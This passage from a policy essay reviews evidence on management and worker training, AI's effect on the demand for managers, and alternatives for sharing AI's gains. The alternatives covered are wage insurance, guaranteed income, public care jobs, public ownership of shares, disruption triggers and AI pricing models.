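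The best-known trial involved large textile firms near Mumbai. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave some plants several months of free help from consultants, who taught managers to record defects, maintain machines and track stock. Other plants received only a short assessment. Productivity in the first group rose by 17% within a year. When the researchers returned about nine years after the trial began, these plants had dropped about half of the new practices, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked time. But they were still better managed and performed better than the comparison plants. The owners had also introduced many of the practices in other plants they owned.

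A training course is a much smaller intervention than months of consultancy. David McKenzie (2021) pooled trials of business training for small firms in developing countries and found average gains of about 5% in sales and 10% in profits. These gains are useful but easy to miss in a single trial, because small firms' profits vary so much from month to month.

Training can also help supervisors in large factories, if the firm picks the right ones. Adhvaryu, Emir Murathanoglu and Nyshadham asked middle managers in Indian garment factories to recommend supervisors for a course in soft skills, and then chose participants by lottery. The course raised productivity by 12% among the supervisors the managers had recommended least, but had no effect among those they had recommended most. The managers seem to have used places on the course to keep supervisors they didn't want to lose. If other firms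 do the same, they may spend their training budgets on the people who learn least.

AI might replace some of this training by giving managers advice directly. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested this with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya. For five months, half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those with weaker businesses did 8% to 10% worse.

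The first version of the paper attributed the split to weaker owners asking harder questions. A later version found that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed. If so, weaker owners needed better judgement, which a good management course tries to teach. Nobody has tested whether combining such a course with the adviser would prevent the losses.

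### Would managers who understand AI redesign jobs?

A manager who knows what AI can do might give a clerk's routine tasks to software and let the clerk handle difficult customers. The manager might also realise that the team needs fewer clerks. No published trial appears to have trained managers in AI and then tracked their staff's jobs and pay.

The experiment at Gap came closest. More than half of the participants were managers or directors, and each pair had to write an "AI Adoption Action Plan" for their part of the business. But Farach and colleagues only had a language model grade the plans. They didn't track whether anyone carried one out or how that affected jobs.

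In the US Census Bureau's survey, the more firms had changed their operations around AI, the more likely they were to report job losses, so redesigning work and cutting jobs may often go together. A trained manager's decisions probably depend more on her incentives than on her knowledge. An AI course may help her find more jobs to cut if her bonus depends on costs, or use her staff better if the firm has more customers than it can serve.

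### Training workers as supervisors

Machine operators can learn to supervise. Rocco Macchiavello and colleagues (2020) worked with 24 garment factories in Bangladesh to train operators of both sexes as supervisors. At the time, women held four out of five production jobs in the industry but only about one in twenty supervisory posts. Production lines where women tried out the role did worse at first than those with male trainees, but caught up after about four months. This suggests that the shortage of female supervisors had little to do with ability. The trial is weaker evidence on how much a trainee gains over her career, because it mainly compared women with men.

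Lassébie and colleagues found that, in rich countries, courses in teamwork, leadership and project management had the largest pay premium of any subject, at more than 8.5%. They point out that the premium could reflect who takes the courses. A firm that has already decided to promote someone may well send her on a leadership course first.

Promotion also can't help many people at once. Suppose an office has 100 clerks and ten supervisors, one of whom leaves each year. If the office trained 20 clerks to be supervisors, 19 of them would still go without a promotion that year unless they found supervisory jobs elsewhere. Clerks can learn to supervise AI agents without needing a vacancy above them, but no trial has tested whether such training raises their pay.

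### Does AI reduce the demand for middle managers?

There may be fewer supervisory jobs to train for. The number of supervisors a firm needs is roughly

number of staff × hours of supervision each needs ÷ hours a supervisor has.

If 100 clerks each need four hours of help and checking a week, and each supervisor has 40 hours a week to provide it, the office needs ten supervisors. If AI answers enough of the clerks' questions to save an hour of that time per clerk, the office needs 7.5. If AI also replaces 20 of the clerks, it needs six. But people have to check what AI produces, and if that adds an hour and a half of supervision per remaining clerk, the office needs nine.

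Young firms built around AI have fewer managers. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared American start-ups built around AI with other start-ups of the same age in the same industry. The AI start-ups had 25% fewer staff, and the share of staff who were managers was roughly 15% lower. Together, these figures imply about 36% fewer managers per firm. The share of entry-level workers was also about 15% lower, so these firms had fewer entry-level jobs as well as fewer management jobs to be promoted into.

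This comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because founders who prefer small teams may also be keener on AI. Start-ups also never had layers of middle managers to remove, so they are a poor guide to what a bank or an insurer will do. In a study of earlier automation, Jay Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu (2021) found that Canadian firms that invested in robots employed more people but fewer managers, and that each remaining supervisor had more staff. AI may well have a similar effect, but nobody has yet shown that it has reduced the number of middle managers across the economy.

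### Who gets the gains from better management?

In most of these studies, owners gained most clearly. The researchers estimate that the Mumbai consultancy raised yearly profits by roughly $300,000, partly by reducing the labour needed to mend faulty cloth. Owners also got most of the return from the soft-skills course for Indian garment workers. In Pakistan, the government sets judges' pay, so a judge who resolves more cases doesn't earn more. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the court system saved about $38 for every dollar it spent on JudgeGPT, because it would otherwise have needed more judges. The public gains from faster justice, but some lawyers may miss out on becoming judges.

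Better management has often created jobs, which may matter more to displaced workers than a pay rise for existing staff. Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar (2018) used a lottery to choose which small and medium-sized Mexican firms received a year of consulting. Five years later, the firms that received it employed about 50% more people than the control group. Their total wage bill had grown by about as much, so pay per worker had not clearly risen.

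Michela Giorcelli (2019) found lasting growth in employment at Italian firms that sent managers to learn from American companies in the 1950s. Her comparison with similar firms that didn't take part is fairly convincing because an unexpected budget cut had kept them out. The Mumbai firms also opened more plants than the control group in the years after the consultancy.

New jobs at a well-managed firm may come at the expense of its rivals. McKenzie and Puerto (2021) checked for this by offering business training to women in some Kenyan markets but not others. Three years later, the trained women had higher sales and profits. Competitors in the same markets had not lost business, so the markets as a whole seem to have grown.

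These firms were mostly small or badly managed, and the consultants weren't teaching them to replace people with software. A well-run American insurer that trains its managers in AI may have less room to grow and more clerks it can do without. The Mexican and Italian results are therefore a reason to run a trial of AI training for managers, with staff numbers and pay among its outcomes, but they don't show what the effects would be.

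## Retraining compared with other ways of sharing the gains

Employers keep most of the return on the training they pay for, and public courses help some displaced workers much more than others. A government that owes displaced workers support could instead top up their wages if their new jobs pay less, give them cash or a public job, or give them a stake in AI companies. These options differ in whom they reach, how much those people gain and what taxpayers pay. They also differ in whether they would still work if employers needed far fewer people, which is when training is likely to do worst.

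### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the gap between her old wage and a lower new one. The United States offered it within Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers displaced by trade. Workers aged 50 or over could get half the gap for up to two years if their new job paid no more than $50,000. In an example from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), a worker who earned $50,000 and takes a new job at $40,000 receives $5,000 a year.

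The scheme paid at most $10,000 in total, so it did little for people with large losses. A bookkeeper who moves from a job paying $30 an hour to a shop job paying $19 loses about $22,000 a year if she works full-time. The scheme would cover half of that, or $11,000 a year, so she would reach the limit in eleven months. A worker whose pay dropped from $50,000 to $37,500 for ten years would get back 8% of the loss.

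The larger benefit was that people went back to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues followed 76,500 displaced workers and compared those just over 50 with those just under. Because disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, they subtracted the difference between the same two age groups among workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed. Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, though the effect was gone after four. Not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more over those four years than the $68,630 they would otherwise have earned, and they didn't end up in noticeably worse jobs.

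The government also gained more than it spent. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and brought in or saved about $10,800 through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

Wage insurance looks much better than most training, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Workers just under 50 could still train under the same programme, and trainees earn little while they study. Hyman's earlier study found that the training paid off over ten years, whereas this study stops after four. Using evidence from Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, by Hyman, Kovak and Naff, found that wage insurance and the training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

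Fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible for the scheme, and employers didn't know which ones. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that if every displaced worker were covered, employers might offer lower wages because they would know the government was topping them up. A Canadian trial with a more generous subsidy had only modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Congress has let the American scheme lapse, so nobody displaced since the end of June 2022 can use it.

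### Cash without conditions

The largest recent American evidence on cash payments comes from a trial by the research organisation OpenResearch, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions attached. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 a year on average.

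People who got the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less, and the share working or looking for work fell by 4.1 percentage points. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Other adults in the household also worked less, so each extra dollar of cash left the household about 72 cents better off. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They reported higher well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third.

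Cash alone did not lead to more retraining. Recipients spent somewhat more on education, but the money had no significant effect on degrees earned, and their jobs were no better. This gives little support to Parr's suggestion that people might use a basic income to retrain. However, the estimates were larger for younger participants. Few participants had just lost a career, so displaced workers might use the money differently.

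Smaller trials seem to show the opposite. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, finds that 30 randomised trials raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the four largest, which had more than half of all recipients, lowered it by 3.2 points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a campaign group's memo on over 40 pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment. The large trials are more convincing because many small ones lost touch with a lot of their participants. The large trials show a moderate fall in work, which would matter less if there weren't enough jobs anyway.

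Cost is the bigger problem with paying everybody. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner calculate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that $15,000 a year for each American would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. About 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced in 2023–25, so the same money would give each of them $2 million. A universal income is therefore a very expensive way to compensate workers who lose their jobs, though it makes more sense if most people's work loses its value.

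### What a public dollar buys

Economists compare such different policies by their marginal value of public funds. In Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, this is

value per public dollar = what the policy is worth to its recipients ÷ its net cost to the government.

The net cost includes later changes in taxes and benefits, so the result for training depends heavily on how long the gains last. Suppose a course costs the government $10,000 and raises a trainee's pay by $2,000 a year, of which she pays a quarter in tax. If the gain lasts ten years, she keeps $15,000 and the government recovers $5,000. The value is 15,000 ÷ 5,000, or $3 per dollar. If the gain lasts only three years, it is 4,500 ÷ 8,500, or about 53 cents. (This ignores interest and any pay she loses while studying.)

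| Policy | Value per public dollar | If employers need far fewer people |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance for displaced workers over 50 | No net cost | Pays only people who find a job |
| Training for workers displaced by trade | $2.70 | Helps only where there are vacancies |
| Guaranteed income | About $1 | Still pays |
| Unemployment insurance | $0.40 to $1 | Pays until benefits run out |

The guaranteed-income figure comes from Vivalt and colleagues, and the others come from Hyman and colleagues. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies and found that those for adults were generally worth between 50 cents and $2 per dollar, while spending on children's health and education was often worth much more. At $2.70, training for displaced workers can be good value by the standards of adult programmes, but that figure comes from one programme with up to three years of study. A badly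 chosen short course could easily be worth less than the cash.

The measure also gives a dollar's worth of help the same weight whoever receives it, whether a laid-off programmer with savings or a receptionist who can't pay her rent. A government might reasonably choose unemployment insurance for the receptionist, even at 80 cents per dollar, because she needs the money now.

### Public jobs in care and education

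Training and wage insurance both depend on an employer who is hiring. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, proposes using public revenue from AI to create jobs. He argued in January 2026 that the United States lacks millions of workers in child care, elder care, disability support and school counselling because nobody pays for them. Eight million children, for example, go to schools without a counsellor. The new jobs would pay decently, so they would help the workers as well as the people they serve.

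In a newer essay, which Irwin and Brown describe, Sperling puts full employment ahead of cash payments. When employers compete for staff, workers can turn down bad offers and ask for higher pay. Cash also helps people refuse a bad job, but it doesn't give them a better one.

There is some evidence that people value the work itself. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp in which a job improved well-being more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. They also cite a survey that asked Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work, in which 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. Conditions in a refugee camp are very different from those in an insurance office, and 39% isn't a majority, but both results support Parr's claim that most people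 want more from work than money.

Sperling compares universal income schemes costing $3 trillion or more a year with a package that includes 20 million jobs at $75,000 each. The jobs alone would cost $1.5 trillion. Creating that many makes little sense at present, because only 7.07 million Americans were unemployed in October 2026 and most of the new carers and counsellors would have to leave other employers. A smaller programme could start now and grow if unemployment rose.

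Dynan and colleagues consider care a better candidate than the public works of the 1930s because construction now needs more skill and equipment. Some care work needs little preparation, but Sperling's list also includes psychologists, who take years to train. Higher public pay could attract displaced clerks to these jobs without pushing down the wages of people already in them. It could also fix one weakness of retraining for physical and personal work, which is that much of this work pays badly.

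### Taxes, shares and pledges

AI taxes and public wealth funds are ways to raise money, so they compete with training less directly than cash or jobs do. Suppose a public fund owned $1 trillion of company shares and paid out 4% a year, or $40 billion. That money could give every American adult a dividend of about $150, or it could pay for 1.4 million people to spend a year in Year Up, at $28,290 each. Someone who has just lost $12,500 a year would gain far more from a place on a course that works than from $150.

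Proposals from 2026 include taxes on computing power or on companies' use of AI, higher taxes on capital in general, and public ownership of shares. Dynan and colleagues point out that a tax on AI companies needs a definition of an AI company, which is hard to write when banks and shops use AI too. Firms can't avoid public ownership as they avoid taxes, since avoiding tax leaves more for shareholders, who would include the public. But public ownership exposes the public to losses, and politicians may be tempted to interfere with the companies.

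Saffron Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, think it is dangerous to wait and redistribute later. (Huang works at Anthropic, and Sam Manning also co-wrote the index of workers' capacity to adapt.) They object to relying on a universal income or on AI companies' pledges to give away part of very large future profits, because by the time either is needed, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to escape taxes, and people whose labour nobody needs will have little to bargain with. They would instead spread skills, access to AI and ownership of capital early. For example, a haulage company seeking approval for driverless lorries might have to give its drivers shares and help them find new work.

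This is a good argument against promising a universal income instead of acting now, and also an argument against relying only on skills, which, unlike shares, lose their value if machines can do everything. But if powerful owners can stop a government from taxing them, it might also fail to protect small shareholders, and people short of money may sell their shares early. Pledges have a further weakness, because a company that replaces clerks with software that is barely cheaper than they are may never make enough profit to trigger one.

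Some proposals tie support to the amount of disruption. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with different measures for three levels of unemployment, which Fortune (2026) reports are 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" rate. The government would turn to permanent support, such as a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or other ways of sharing ownership, only at the third level. Anthropic also pledged $350 million to help address the disruption, according to Gizmodo. That is about $140 for each American displaced in a year, which is enough to fund research and trials but not compensation.

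Triggers are useful because Congress may be slow to act in a crisis, but unemployment is a poor measure to base them on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid progress, unemployment settles at 6%, which would pass the first of Anthropic's trigger levels but not the second. Yet the share of adults with a job falls from about 60% to 52%, partly because of ageing. The fall in hiring of young workers hasn't set off a trigger, since unemployment was 4.0% in November. The share of adults in work, adjusted for age, would be a better trigger. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting to buy shares for the public when capital's share of income passes a set level.

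### How should an AI company set its price?

An AI company could also try to share the gains through its prices. A low price gives more people access to AI, but it makes the workers who compete with AI worse off. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, work out how a company that cares about society should weigh the two. In their model, one company controls an AI that can do exactly the same work as people in some occupation. Its best price follows the rule

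(price − cost) ÷ price = M ÷ e,

where cost is the cost of supplying a little more AI, e is how strongly buyers respond to the price, and M depends on what the company wants. If it wants only profit, M is 1. Caring about the benefits to everybody else lowers M, and caring about disruption to workers' wages raises it.

Lehr and Restrepo then assume that AI can do an occupation's work for half of what workers now earn. If the job pays $40,000, AI costs $20,000 to run. A company interested only in profit would at first charge about 32% above cost, or $26,400. Since buyers can't tell the AI's work from a person's, the people still in the job could earn no more than that. A company that also valued the benefits to society would charge 15% above cost, or $23,000. Customers would gain, but the remaining workers would lose another $3,400 a year.

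If the company also wanted to limit disruption, it would add about 33% in the lowest-paid occupations but only 15% in the best-paid ones. It would then lower its prices in the low-paid occupations as workers moved elsewhere. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that, except perhaps in the very short run, a socially minded company should charge close to its costs. They also oppose taxing AI to protect workers, because a company with this much market power already charges too much, and a tax would raise the price further.

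The case against a tax is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on there being one seller. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that when several AI companies compete, prices are already close to cost and the concern for workers carries more weight. Several companies do sell models that can draft the same letter or write the same program. (Restrepo is also on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

The model also gives little weight to low pay itself, because many low-paid workers live in households that aren't poor. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income. Household income matters if the goal is equality, but solidarity is about what the cashier loses, regardless of what others in her household earn. The concern about disruption is closer to solidarity than the concern about equality is.

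Still, keeping the price of AI high is a clumsy way to protect workers, because every customer pays more and the AI company keeps much of the money. A government could instead let the price fall and use taxes to compensate workers. Lehr and Restrepo find that such redistribution gives the company less reason to keep its price high. In their model, a tax on profits would also do less harm than a tax on each use of AI, because the price that earns the most profit before the tax still earns the most after it. In practice, though, lower profits may discourage investment.

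### What goes with training and what replaces it

Training needs some of these policies to work. A 35-year-old clerk who wants to become a nurse needs something to live on for several years, and unemployment insurance usually replaces about half her wage for 26 weeks. Trade Adjustment Assistance dealt with this by extending the payments. Since unconditional cash didn't produce more degrees in the OpenResearch trial, tying the extra income to a course seems sensible. It shouldn't last longer than the course, because generous benefits can also delay the search for a job. Helping people find a job afterwards is cheap by comparison. The United States has room to spend more on both, since its public spending on training and employment services, as a share of GDP, is less than a fifth of the average for rich countries.

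For a 58-year-old secretary, wage insurance mostly replaces training. Eligible workers in the American scheme were no more likely than others to change industry, although its supporters had hoped it would let people learn a new one on the job. The insurance gets her back to work and reduces her loss of pay for two years, which may be all she wants if she plans to retire at 62. If she can't find any job, it pays nothing, and she would need longer unemployment benefits, an earlier pension or a public job.

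A 23-year-old who has never had a job has no previous wage for wage insurance to protect, and often can't claim unemployment benefits. She needs a job in which she can learn. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments might subsidise or encourage cooperation among employers to keep junior posts open. If AI does the junior work for almost nothing, the subsidy would have to cover most of her wage, and it would in effect be a training programme.
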